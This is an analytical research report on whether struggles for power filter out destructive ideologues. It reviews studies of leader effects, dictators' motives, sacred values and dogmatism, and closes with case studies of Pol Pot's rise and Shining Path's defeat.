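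One problem with these grades is that Woods might have thought a king clever because his country did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer addressed this by looking at how inbred each ruler was. Royal families often married their relatives, which lowered the average mental ability of their children, but nobody at the time knew about this effect. Much of the inbreeding had also built up over generations of such marriages. It therefore made some rulers less able for reasons that had little to do with the state of the country.

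Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was slightly more inbred than the typical child of a brother and sister. He did not walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who was much less inbred, took the throne in 1759, and Spain prospered during his reign. Across the whole sample, rulers who were one standard deviation more able expanded their state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. Able rulers fought fewer international wars but won more of their battles.

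A monarch's ability made almost no difference where a parliament or similar body substantially limited the monarch's power. These monarchs had also inherited their thrones, so their small effects are more likely due to the limits on their power than to better selection. The same may be true of leaders in modern democracies, in which case the absence of leader effects there is not evidence that elections filter anyone out. Limits on power and better selection could also each be part of the explanation in democracies.

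The study measured rulers' ability, and Woods deliberately left moral traits out of his grades. A contest for power would presumably have kept out someone like Carlos II. But if it selected for ability regardless of doctrine, the ideologues who won would be more capable than a random ideologue, and probably more dangerous. The measures of success also reflect the ruler's interests, so a 16 per cent gain in territory counts as good performance even if it was a catastrophe for the people who lived there.

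The four designs can detect different things:

| Study | What it compares | What it can detect | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | Growth before and after 57 chance deaths | Whether successive leaders differ enough to change growth | Which traits differ, or why an effect is absent |
| Berry and Fowler | Real and shuffled orders of leaders | Whether leaders matter more than chance would suggest | Whether selection or restraint explains a null result |
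| Easterly and Pennings | Growth under one leader and under others in the same country | Individuals with unusually clear effects | The effects of most individual leaders |
| Ottinger and Voigtländer | More and less inbred monarchs | The effect of ability in rulers who inherited power | The effect of a ruler's beliefs or aims |

### From growth to violence

Economic growth is a poor measure of the harm that ideologues do, because a government can murder a minority while its economy booms. Jones and Olken therefore also applied their method to armed conflict and found no unusual change after leaders died.

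This is weak evidence that leaders do not affect violence. Fifty-seven leaders' deaths, with five years on either side of each, cover only 570 years of national history. If a mass killing hypothetically began once in every 200 of those years, the sample would contain about three. The conflict measure also had only four levels, and the highest began at 1,000 deaths a year, so a leader who escalated a war from 2,000 deaths a year to 200,000 would not have changed the score.

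Political scientists have instead asked whether certain kinds of leader are more violent. Jeff Colgan compared revolutionary leaders, who take power by force and then try to transform the state and society, with other leaders since 1945. He found that states under revolutionary leaders were more prone to international conflict, even after the upheaval of the revolution had ended. He thinks this is partly because revolutions select for ruthless risk-takers.

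Nam Kyu Kim found that between 1955 and 2004, revolutionary leaders were more likely than other leaders to begin a genocide or a politicide, which is the mass killing of people for their political allegiance. Kim attributes this to their commitment to transforming society, their tolerance of risk and their belief that violence works. They also tend to command disciplined, loyal organisations that can carry out a massacre. Exclusionary ideologies, which deny some groups a place in society, also seemed to contribute.

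Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,400 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. Horowitz and Stam found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars included former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Ottinger and Voigtländer quote the three researchers' conclusion that "leaders do matter in systematic ways that we can understand".

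The main difficulty with these studies is that revolutions happen in violent places. A revolutionary government often inherits armed opponents, hostile neighbours and a population used to killing, and a moderate in the same position might also have turned to mass violence. Kim found that the killing was not confined to the first years after a revolution, which makes short-term chaos a less convincing explanation but does not rule out lasting causes, such as weak courts or an army that belongs to the ruling party. Leaders also come to power with a movement, so it is hard to say how much of the violence a different leader of the same movement would have avoided.

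If the link is at least partly causal, it is evidence against the idea that any hard contest filters out destructive ideologues, since few contests are harder to win than a revolution. The studies do not compare the winners with the revolutionaries who lost, so they do not show whether revolutionary movements promote the most committed people or attract them in the first place. Either way, the people who end up in power seem to be more dangerous than average.

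### Who did the killing?

Another approach is to examine who was responsible for the worst atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to rivalry between great powers and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

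They also classified the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of regime. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million deaths, or 69 per cent of the total, and clearly non-fanatical ones for 16 per cent. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent.

If these figures are roughly right, destructive ideologues have won power several times, with terrible results. They did not have to give up their doctrine first. Althaus and colleagues point out that Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and that Lenin was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. But a list of atrocities leaves out ideologues who sought power and failed, so it shows that some get through the filter but not how many are stopped.

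The figures also depend on several judgement calls, which the paper sets out openly.

- Famines count only if someone caused or worsened them on purpose. The list includes the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, which Stalin appears to have deliberately made worse. It leaves out about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India.
- The Second World War appears as three separate entries. Grouping them would leave fewer fanatical entries in the top ten, though not fewer deaths.
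- The death tolls are not adjusted for world population. With such an adjustment, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten and reduce the fanatical entries from eight to seven.
- The Atlantic and the Arab slave trades are missing because most of their victims, more than 15 million in each case, died before 1800.

Adding the missing deaths gives a rough idea of how much these choices matter. Including both sets of famines and counting the Great Leap Forward as fanatical lowers the fanatical share from 69 to about 66 per cent. Counting the Great Leap Forward as a mistake instead lowers the share to 56 per cent. Adding 30 million deaths from the slave trades as well, despite their dates, lowers it to 51 per cent. Fanaticism remains the largest category, but its lead depends on treating deaths from greed and neglect as a separate problem.

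Critics reasonably complain that the headline figure understates killing by states that were not fanatical. Colonial governments and slave traders could cause millions of deaths without hating their victims or having any grand doctrine. Liberal states have also helped others kill. In 1965 and 1966, Western powers gave encouragement and intelligence to the Indonesian army and its allies, who killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in a purge of communists.

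Fanatical anti-communism may have driven the Indonesian killings, but counting them as a case of fanaticism shows how far the category can stretch. The definition of fanaticism includes willingness to use any means, and anyone who organises a massacre comes close to meeting that part of it. The paper's test for a major driver is also fairly loose, since fanaticism only has to be one of the few most important causes. A stricter test would be whether the killing would have happened under a leader with the same enemies and ambitions but no doctrine.

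The reader who cited the Mongol conquests in reply to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thinks the same atrocities would often have happened under a different leader. In this view, wars of conquest are a constant of history and depend mainly on one side becoming much stronger than another, while ideology is "just an occasional rider on top". The reader blames ideology only for atrocities that were useless even to the people who ordered them, such as Stalin's Great Purge. That is probably too narrow. While the Nazis were fighting for survival, they used trains and guards to murder Jews who could have worked for them, which is hard to explain as ordinary conquest.

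Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines the two explanations in a model that starts with the desire for territory and adds hostility between groups. Using data for 1800 to 2020, he found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were each associated with mass atrocities, and that religion had a stronger association than ethnicity. These associations fit the idea that doctrine makes conquest deadlier, but they do not prove that the beliefs caused the killing.

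The totals are also uncertain. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) estimates that mass killings have claimed between 80 million and 200 million lives since 1900. That range is so wide that the difference between 60 and 70 per cent means little. It is safer to conclude that ideologues were responsible for a large share of the worst violence, and non-ideologues for much of the rest.

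### How much can leader effects reveal about ideologues?

When an autocrat dies, economic growth changes more than it would if autocrats had little choice in how they ruled. This is hard to reconcile with Habryka's view that an autocrat's position dictates how cruel he has to be, although the position may dictate some minimum of repression.

The growth studies provide much less evidence about whether contests filter out ideologues. Leaders can differ in competence, honesty or choice of advisers, all of which affect growth, so a contest could exclude every destructive ideologue and still leave large differences between the winners.

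A rough calculation suggests that Jones and Olken's test would give much the same result whether the filter was perfect or did not exist. If 2 per cent of leaders were destructive ideologues and each lowered growth by a disastrous 5 percentage points a year, they would contribute about 0.5 to the variance in leader quality (0.02 × 0.98 × 5²), out of a total of about 2.25 (1.5²). Removing all of them would reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 points to about 1.3, and J from 1.31 to about 1.24. But with only 57 deaths, chance alone typically moves J by almost 0.2.

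## Does ideological commitment help or hurt in a struggle for power?

Growth figures cannot identify ideologues, because greedy rulers can ruin an economy as thoroughly as devoted ones. Testing whether ideologues do well in contests for power requires evidence about rulers' motives. In *Only In It for Power and Wealth*, Thorsen (2020) collected such evidence for almost 300 dictators and compared their motives with how they came to power.

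Habryka expects fierce competition to keep fanatics out. Thorsen, a political scientist, instead expects the danger of competing to deter people who aren't fanatics. Somebody who wants to be rich can go into business, which is much safer than leading a guerrilla war and more likely to pay. Those who choose the guerrilla war should therefore mostly want something money cannot buy, such as a different kind of society. An easy route to power, such as inheriting a throne, does not deter people who mainly want money.

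She adds that the route to power can also change the person who takes it. Years of fighting a government that seems unjust deepen a rebel's grievances, while a prince who grows up in a palace may never meet anyone with a grievance. The first mechanism works at the entry stage, while the second works during the contest and turns contestants into believers rather than selecting among them.

### Twenty dictators and 297 obituaries

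Thorsen first drew 20 dictators at random from a list of those who had ruled for at least six months between the Second World War and 2008. She wrote a case study of each and scored his motives from 1 (self-interested) to 5 (ideological). Signs of ideology included having a modest income, giving up power voluntarily, and adopting policies that hurt the ruler's winning coalition or helped people outside it. Twelve of the 20 scored 4 or 5. Four scored 1, including Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire and Fulgencio Batista of Cuba, who each stole enormous sums from their treasuries.

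Five of the 20 had gone to prison for political activity before they ruled. They averaged 4.6 on the scale, compared with 3.1 for the other 15. One was Abdul Rahman al-Iryani of North Yemen, who spent 15 years in prison for opposing the country's ruling imam and was minutes from execution when the imam pardoned him. But the correlation was 0.41, and in a sample this small, one at least that strong would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. There were also clear exceptions, such as Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who inherited the throne of Bhutan at 17 and scored 5. The guerrilla category had only two members, and one of them, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, was a lawyer who came to power by winning an election.

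The larger study used obituaries of 297 dictators, mostly from the *New York Times*. Thorsen read up to four for each man and judged his motives on a scale from 0 to 3. She rated 25 per cent as very ideological and another 44 per cent as relatively ideological. She then ranked the roads to power by difficulty:

1. inheriting power
2. rising through the existing government or ruling party
3. coming from the military
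4. coming from the opposition
5. fighting as a guerrilla.

She also recorded who had been in prison, leaving out minor offences. The table gives her main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. Chance could easily produce an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero.

| What the comparison holds constant | Increase in ideological motive per step up the road scale | Increase for having been in prison |
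|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.54 (0.12) |
| The previous dictator's motive | 0.10 (0.07) | 0.51 (0.14) |
| The previous dictator's road or prison record | 0.09 (0.06) | 0.41 (0.15) |
| Both | 0.13 (0.07) | 0.37 (0.16) |

The first estimate implies that a guerrilla scores about 0.4 points higher than a hereditary ruler on the three-point range. In the other rows, the link between a dictator's route to power and motive is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimates hardly change, but the sample falls from 276 dictators to between 148 and 175 because many had no earlier dictator to compare them with. The prison result is larger and remains significant in all four comparisons.

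Support is weaker on a second measure of motive, which counts only direct statements in the obituaries, such as a remark that a man wanted power at all costs. On that measure, the five-step scale has no clear link with motive, though the results for prison and rebel activity partly hold up. The results for the five roads also don't quite match Thorsen's predictions. Men who rose through the existing government were more ideological than expected, and those with military careers were less ideological than the rest.

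### Why the winners are not enough

The sample contains no one who sought power and failed, so it cannot give a pass ratio. If ten of 100 rebel leaders take power and five of those ten are believers, the ratio still depends on how many of the original 100 were believers. If 50 were, believers won as often as the others and the ratio is 1. If 80 were, 5 of 80 believers won, compared with 5 of the 20 others, so the ratio is 0.25 and the contest strongly filtered out believers. If only 20 were, the ratio is 4 and the contest favored believers.

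Even a contest that filters strongly against believers can leave many of them among the winners. In the case with 80 believers, the contest was a strong filter, but half of the winners were still believers because the danger had kept most other people from taking part.

The coding could also exaggerate the link. An obituary writer who knows that a man spent ten years in prison for communism will probably call him a committed communist, so the prison term may partly cause the rating it seems to predict. Thorsen acknowledges this, and her partial answer is that dictators with harder roads to power were also less corrupt and lived more modestly, which is easier to observe than a motive. But those facts also come from obituaries, and only 119 of the dictators had an obituary that described how they lived.

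Other judges might also have scored the same men differently. A trained assistant who recoded 50 of the dictators largely agreed with Thorsen, but tended to see somewhat more self-interest. Specialists on Uganda told Thorsen that Idi Amin was a sincere patriot, so she calls him highly ideological, but in the obituary data he is among the relatively self-interested.

Most importantly, she coded dictators by motive, not fanaticism. She counts dictators as ideological if they sincerely want to serve other people, or some favoured group. Her top category includes Julius Nyerere, the socialist president of Tanzania, and Lee, who made Singapore rich, as well as Pol Pot. On average, ideological dictators used violent repression less than selfish ones, although those whose doctrines excluded part of the population used it more than other ideologues did. A dangerous road to power may therefore select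 for people like Nyerere as much as for people like Pol Pot.

She found that former guerrillas were among the dictators least likely to step down voluntarily, and that having been in prison also made a dictator less likely to do so. If a destructive ideologue does gain power after guerrilla war or prison, others can't count on him to retire.

### Offers that backfire

Selectorate theory implies that believers lose the competition for supporters, but only if those supporters have a price.

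*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether material offers can win over people with sacred values. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

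Each participant read one version of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One set of versions for the settlers went as follows.

- Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- The same deal, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The original deal, but the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

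The money made people who disliked compromise but did not rule it out less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The same pattern appeared when the extra benefit was a life in peace and prosperity, so the offer did not have to involve cash to insult absolutists.

The concession by the other side made absolutists less hostile. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell by about three quarters. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. Participants seem to have cared that the other side had also given up something sacred, since the concession did not make them think the deal was more likely to work.

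This is an advantage for a believer who leads a movement of believers. A rival who tries to buy the leader's followers may only make them more loyal, so the leader might need to pay them much less than the $500,000 each in the earlier example.

The same results suggest that sacred values can hurt by making alliances harder to form. Many alliances rest on jobs, money or territory, and an outsider who offers these to absolutists may start a quarrel. But absolutists are open to some bargains. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that talks about the right of return could follow if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948. A contender who understands what potential allies hold sacred can offer them recognition or an apology while giving up little.

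The participants were ordinary members of the two populations who were judging an offer from an enemy people, and they faced no consequences for rejecting it. A party official choosing between two factions of his own party, with his career at stake, may be more willing to trade his support for personal gain.

### Devoted fighters

In an armed struggle, supporters have to risk their lives. The anthropologist Scott Atran uses the term "devoted actor" for someone who does so because of sacred values and identity fusion, the feeling that one's identity and the group's are the same. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) argues that devoted actors often beat stronger opponents. People who fight for pay can be expected to stop once their likely losses exceed the reward, but devoted actors keep going, which gives them time to recover while the stronger side reaches the limit of what it is willing to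 spend.

One of his examples is Islamic State, which routed the Iraqi army in 2014 with far fewer men, no heavy weapons and no air force. The United States had armed and backed the Iraqi side, and President Obama agreed with his intelligence chief that it had misjudged both sides' will to fight. American officials also misjudged the will to fight in Afghanistan, where their allies collapsed in 2021, and in Ukraine, where the defenders held out in 2022.

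These cases make it hard to believe that fanaticism is always a handicap, but they are a poor guide to how often it helps, because Atran chose them to illustrate the idea. He also counts the defenders of Masada and the Alamo as devoted, and they died. He argues that Britain fought on in 1940, while France gave in, because the British were more united and more attached to their liberal values. If so, people who are not fanatics can be just as devoted, and a destructive ideologue has an advantage only against rivals whose followers are less devoted.

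Devotion also depends on the people around the believer. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as very stable and resistant to social influence, and cites evidence that exclusion makes people who identify strongly with a group even more loyal to it. A government that drives a radical movement underground may therefore make the remaining members more devoted. But in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die after learning that their peers were less willing than they were. The change was about as large for sacred values as for other values. This fits Habryka's observation that many members of such movements mellow when their surroundings change. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep their followers away from doubters.

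Many of the people a dictator relies on may not be devoted to his cause. According to *Banal but brutal* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), career pressure rather than ideology leads military officers to protect or overthrow dictators. An ideologue who controls promotions could therefore use an army that does not share his beliefs, but he could also lose it to anyone who offers its officers better prospects. His devoted followers would thus help him more during an insurgency than after it.

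### Awareness of one's own errors

An ideologue who seldom notices his mistakes should lose to rivals who correct theirs. *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* (Max Rollwage, Raymond Dolan and Stephen Fleming, 2018) tested for this weakness using a task with no political content. Participants saw two patches of dots, judged which contained more, and rated their confidence. People with radical political views, on the left or the right, were no less accurate than others, but they were worse at telling their correct answers from their mistakes. They also lowered their confidence less when further evidence showed that they had chosen wrongly. These results appeared in a sample of 381 people and again in a second sample of 417.

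An overlapping team led by Lion Schulz reported in 2020 that dogmatic people were also less inclined to look at extra information before making a final decision, even when they were unsure and the information would have helped. Their study, *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, had more than 700 participants.

Using dots makes these experiments stronger. If radicals had misjudged only political claims, the cause might have been loyalty to their side. Errors about dots suggest a more general habit of mind, which could also affect how someone judges a rival's strength or an army's mood.

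But the differences were small, and a small handicap is a weak filter. In the earlier example of a ten-round career, a handicap of 20 per cent in each round produced a pass ratio of about 0.1. If poor awareness of error gave a dogmatist a handicap of only 2 per cent, the ratio would be about 0.82 (0.98¹⁰). The participants were also members of the public sitting at computers, whereas an aspiring ruler has advisers who may notice errors he misses, unless he punishes them for saying so.

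### Revolutionaries before and after victory

In *Revolutionary leaders* (1976), Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank compared what leaders of successful revolutions said and wrote before and after victory. They wanted to know whether the leaders who kept high office had reasoned differently from those who lost it. Since all of them had been on the winning side, the study is mainly about who loses power after a revolution.

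The kind of measure they used, now usually called integrative complexity, is based on an argument's structure, not its content. It has two components (Tetlock, 1984). Differentiation means recognising that an issue has more than one side, and integration means working out how the sides relate. People who score low judge events by one fixed rule and a few striking facts.

A revolutionary would score low for writing that landlords are parasites and must go. He would score higher for writing that breaking up the estates would win over the tenants but might reduce the harvest, so the new government should begin with idle land.

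Suedfeld and Rank found that the leaders who stayed in high office tended to reason simply before victory and in more complex ways afterwards. Those who fell tended not to make this change. The usual interpretation is that before victory a leader has to keep people committed to one goal despite danger, and doubts or qualifications get in the way, whereas afterwards he has to run railways, feed cities and deal with foreign governments. The Cynefin Co's *Cognitive Complexity* (2008) gives a similar account and extends it to entrepreneurs, whose single-mindedness helps them start an organisation but not run it.

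On this reading, ideological simplicity helps during the revolution and hurts after it, so the filter would remove ideologues after they win power rather than keep them from winning it.

Other explanations are plausible, however. Speeches show what a leader wants an audience to hear, which may differ from what the leader thinks. The Cynefin Co also reports that American presidential candidates keep their message simple until they win and may then shift to more complex thinking. If elected politicians make the same shift, it may have little to do with revolution or fanaticism. The review *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* lists stress and official role among the possible influences on complexity, so taking office might be enough to change how a person talks.

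Losing power could also cause simpler reasoning, rather than result from it. A revolutionary whose comrades push him aside no longer has to explain a budget. He may spend his time writing attacks on the people who betrayed him, which will score low for complexity. Any such study also has few leaders to work with, because few revolutions succeed.

### New methods or new aims?

Even if survivors did start to think in more complex ways, they may have kept their aims. A leader who puts off deporting a minority until next year because the trains are needed at the front has weighed competing considerations, and so has one who gives up on the deportations altogether. The measure cannot distinguish the two, although only the second has become less dangerous.

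Stalin changed his methods when Germany invaded in 1941. He called on people to defend Mother Russia and said less about communism. As Atran recounts, he soon stopped the campaign to eliminate the Russian Orthodox Church and ended political commissars' power to overrule commanders in battle. Once the war had turned in his favour, he restored the commissars' role and again made communist rule a principal aim. Two years before the invasion, Hitler had signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, even though destroying the communist state was a goal of his doctrine. He broke the pact when he thought he could win.

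Temporary retreats like these are useful to anyone with firm aims, good or bad, and not only to fanatics. Atran compares Stalin's choice to Lincoln's decision early in the American Civil War to put national unity ahead of abolishing slavery, even though Lincoln considered abolition a sacred duty. Lincoln later refused Confederate offers to rejoin the Union with slavery intact.

Thorsen helps explain why a contest for power reveals so little about aims. She argues that all dictators behave alike under a serious threat, because a selfish ruler needs power to enrich himself and an ideologue needs it to carry out his programme. In her account, their motives show once the threat has passed.

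Her obituary data give little support to the hope that governing usually makes people give up their beliefs. In 89 per cent of cases she saw no substantial change in a dictator's motives while he ruled. About 5 per cent became more self-interested, and 4 per cent changed their ideology, for example from extreme to more moderate communism. Short obituaries probably miss some changes, and the figures start when the dictator took office, so they do not show how many zealots had become more moderate before then.

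Stalin is again hard to classify. Thorsen thinks that belief may have motivated him in his youth but that he mainly wanted personal power by the time he ruled. She accepts, though, that forced collectivisation may have had an ideological motive. If she is right, the struggle for power changed a believer but did not make him safe.

Some rulers do not compromise. Marcello Caetano, who took over the Portuguese dictatorship in 1968, insisted on keeping the colonies after much of his own coalition had turned against doing so. He lost power in 1974, and Thorsen thinks this refusal may have contributed. Al-Iryani replaced a conservative prime minister with a radical moderniser who had no power base, which angered Saudi Arabia and the tribal leaders who largely controlled the army. He also lost power in 1974. In both cases a doctrine damaged the ruler's position, as the argument for a filter predicts,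 but it had not kept either man from gaining power.

The flexible believers may differ from the rest in the kind of feedback they get. A party leader who misjudges a rival can find out within weeks, and if he survives he is likely to be more careful. But he gets no comparable evidence that history has no destination or that the people he hates are harmless. He can therefore become an excellent judge of factions, timing and force while keeping the ultimate aims he had at 25. The "pragmatic compartmentalization" that Althaus and colleagues describe could arise this way, without any unusual gift for self-deception.

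The dot experiments count somewhat against this account, since they suggest that dogmatism spreads into unrelated judgements. Both could be true if people vary in how far their dogmatism spreads. A long struggle would then eliminate many believers whose dogmatism affects everything they do, and leave those who can confine it to their aims. The pass ratio for believers as a whole could be well below 1, but the ones who got through would still be unusually capable. Mao, who learned from military defeats without giving up on revolution, may have been one of them.

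### Dark traits

Malevolence could also help a person win power, whether or not they have an ideology. The best evidence on psychopathy comes mostly from workplaces. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many earlier studies in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in that role.

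The first correlation was below 0.1, and even a correlation of 0.1 would have only a modest effect on who gets to the top. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone whose psychopathy is two standard deviations above average would be about 1.7 times as likely as someone with average psychopathy to be in the top 1 per cent for leadership. Promotion in a company may also be a poor guide to who rises in a civil war, where callousness is probably more useful.

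For *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros asked experts to rate the personalities of leaders who had competed in elections around the world, then compared a small group of autocrats with the rest. The autocrats scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. But the experts already knew how the autocrats had governed, and anyone who knows that a leader jailed journalists is likely to rate him as callous. The study also cannot show whether the traits helped the autocrats win or grew stronger afterward.

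If dark traits do help, they could raise the pass ratio for some ideologues. A believer who lies easily and feels little guilt can flatter allies he plans to betray and hide the parts of his programme that would frighten them, while a more scrupulous believer in the same doctrine might lose because he told them the truth.

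## How did the Khmer Rouge leadership win power, and what ended it?

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communists, ruled the country from April 1975 to January 1979. Their leader, Pol Pot, is one of the clearest examples of a destructive ideologue, because his policies killed a large share of the population and brought down his own government. He rose through a student circle, a small illegal party and a civil war, any of which could in principle have filtered him out.

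### The Paris circle

Pol Pot, then called Saloth Sar, was studying radio engineering in Paris when Cambodian students there founded a secret Marxist group in 1951. *Pol Pot* (Short, 2004), a biography based partly on interviews with surviving Khmer Rouge leaders, describes how the group recruited. The organisers first held a meeting about ending French rule in Cambodia, at which nobody mentioned communism. They then approached promising people one by one and put them in cells of three to six. Members did not know who belonged to the other cells.

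This was mostly selection at entry. Keng Vannsak, who later became a firm anti-communist, went to the first meetings and lost interest because he found them too doctrinaire. Others reportedly left because of the demands of Ieng Sary, who ran the group and would bang on a comrade's door at six in the morning with political work. Those who stayed could put up with dogma and discipline, though they still disagreed. One member, Hou Yuon, warned that abolishing a social class was not the same as getting rid of the individuals in it, but according to Short, Pol Pot had no such doubts.

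Pol Pot seemed an unlikely future ruler at the time, because the group chose its leaders by their diplomas, and he had only a middle-school certificate and had failed his second-year exams. He later admitted that he hadn't really understood Marx. He found Stalin's history of the Soviet party easier, and learned from it that a party grows stronger by purging traitors and doubters. Short considers the book a crucial influence, but points out that communist parties all over the world used it as a primer, so it cannot explain on its own why Cambodia's became so violent.

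### The party leadership, 1960–63

In September 1960, 21 Cambodian communists held a secret congress in a vacant room at Phnom Penh's railway station. They had to decide how to deal with Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the country's ruler, who was friendly to communist states but repressed communists at home. According to Country Studies' *The KPRP Second Congress*, Tou Samouth favoured cooperating with Sihanouk, while Pol Pot, Ieng Sary and Son Sen wanted to resist him. The congress chose Samouth as party secretary and Nuon Chea as his deputy, with Pol Pot ranked third.

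Early in 1962 Sihanouk's police arrested members of the party's legal front organisation and closed its newspaper. In July they caught and killed Samouth, who was living in the capital disguised as a labourer. Short writes that nobody has convincingly established who betrayed him. Nuon Chea would normally have taken over, but he had withdrawn from much of his party work after rumours that he had obtained the money for a house improperly, so Pol Pot became acting leader instead. The money had in fact come from the Vietnamese communists, who had meant the payment to stay secret.

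After the killing, the leadership considered whether to move to the countryside for safety. Pol Pot argued against moving because he expected to have a better chance of keeping the post in a vote held in Phnom Penh than in a rural area where veterans of the war against the French, such as So Phim, had more influence. Early in 1963, 17 or 18 people met for a day in a city apartment and elected him. Within weeks Sihanouk published his name on a list of suspected leftists, and he left for a Vietnamese communist camp on the border.

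Secretive communists had an advantage because the police removed those who worked in the open. A government that crushes legal opposition but misses the underground can unintentionally raise the pass ratio of ideologues. Pol Pot also had luck and some tactical skill. It is less clear that his extremism helped him. Country Studies calls Nuon Chea an ally of the cooperative Samouth, yet Nuon Chea served as Pol Pot's deputy throughout the regime, so the line between moderates and hardliners was not clear. Without the rumours about the house, the party might have had a different leader but much the same programme.

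### An alliance with the prince

The party began a guerrilla war in the late 1960s, but by early 1970 it had only 2,000 to 3,000 fighters. That March, Lon Nol, the prime minister, overthrew Prince Sihanouk, who was abroad. Sihanouk went to Beijing and, wanting revenge, agreed to an alliance with the communists he had been hunting.

Pol Pot was in Beijing too, though nobody told Sihanouk. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, showed Pol Pot a draft of the prince's appeal to the Cambodian people. Pol Pot's main request was to remove every reference to socialism. He then drafted a message of support and issued it in the names of Hou Yuon and two other left-wing politicians, whom Cambodians respected for their honesty. One of them, Khieu Samphan, became the public face of the movement, and most people thought he led it. When Sihanouk toured the rebel areas in 1973, photographs showed Pol Pot sitting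 off to one side or in a back row. Short estimates that fewer than 200 Cambodians knew who Pol Pot was when he won the war.

Pol Pot did not frighten off allies or announce his plans too early, which are the mistakes ideologues make according to the case for the filter. Sihanouk, the most popular man in the country, could not judge Pol Pot's character or plans because he did not know that Pol Pot was in charge.

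North Vietnam backed Pol Pot to protect the bases and supply routes it used for its war in the south, and China backed him because it wanted a united front against the United States. China gave the alliance $10 million a year, and half of it went to the guerrillas, who bought weapons from corrupt officers in Lon Nol's army. Neither backer would have to live under Pol Pot's government, although Vietnam later suffered heavily for its help.

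As the movement grew, selection within it became stricter. From December 1970 the army took recruits of any background, but the party admitted only poor peasants and turned away students it would have accepted a few years earlier. Kiernan (1985), in *Hur Pol Pot kom till makten*, a Swedish translation of the last chapters of *How Pol Pot Came to Power*, describes the civil war as one of communists against communists. During these years Pol Pot's faction killed many of the Cambodian communists who had trained in North Vietnam and come home to fight. They were experienced revolutionaries, but the leadership suspected them of loyalty to Hanoi.

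### Did the war carry them to power?

The war might have brought the Khmer Rouge to power whatever their leaders believed. Within two weeks of the coup, about 40,000 Vietnamese communist troops in Cambodia attacked Lon Nol's army, and did most of the fighting until the end of 1971. Sihanouk's appeal brought in peasants who had never heard of the party. The United States dropped more than 500,000 tons of bombs on the rebel areas, which drove refugees into cities that could not support them. Khmer Rouge recruiters held political classes among the craters. The movement had about 12,000 regular soldiers at the end of 1970 and four times as many two years later. Kiernan has argued in other work that Pol Pot would not have won without the damage the United States did to Cambodia.

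The journalist William Shawcross went further and suggested that the bombing made the movement more extreme. Short disagrees. Far more bombs fell on Vietnam, and the Vietnamese communists did not create a similar regime. Cambodia's policies also came from a few leaders who had not experienced the bombing themselves. The comparison with Vietnam is good evidence that bombing alone does not produce such a regime, but bombing could still have made a party like Pol Pot's worse.

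Foreign help does not fully explain the victory either. No main Vietnamese unit fought in Cambodia after 1973, and the Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh with their own troops on 17 April 1975. The war and its foreign sponsors probably explain why a tiny party had a chance of winning, while the leaders' beliefs explain much more of what they did afterwards.

If the war alone explains the victory, any leaders of this movement would have won. Their beliefs would not have affected the outcome, and the pass ratio would have been close to 1, so this explanation does not support the case for a filter.

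### Shining Path and the movements that failed

This report includes Pol Pot because he was so extreme. His case disproves the claim that no fanatic can win great power, but it is very weak evidence of how often fanatics win. Estimating that also requires looking at the movements that lost.

Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, began an armed revolt in 1980 under Abimael Guzmán, a former philosophy professor. Like the Khmer Rouge, it was secretive, rigid in its doctrine and brutal to the peasants it claimed to represent. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2025) lists it among the few Marxist rebel groups that had no support from a communist state. Unlike the Khmer Rouge, it also had no popular prince to recruit for it and no neighbouring country's army to fight for it. The Peruvian government put more staff and public services into districts that the rebels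 controlled or contested, and many peasants formed patrols to fight them. In 1992 the police captured Guzmán in Lima, and the revolt soon shrank to a remnant.

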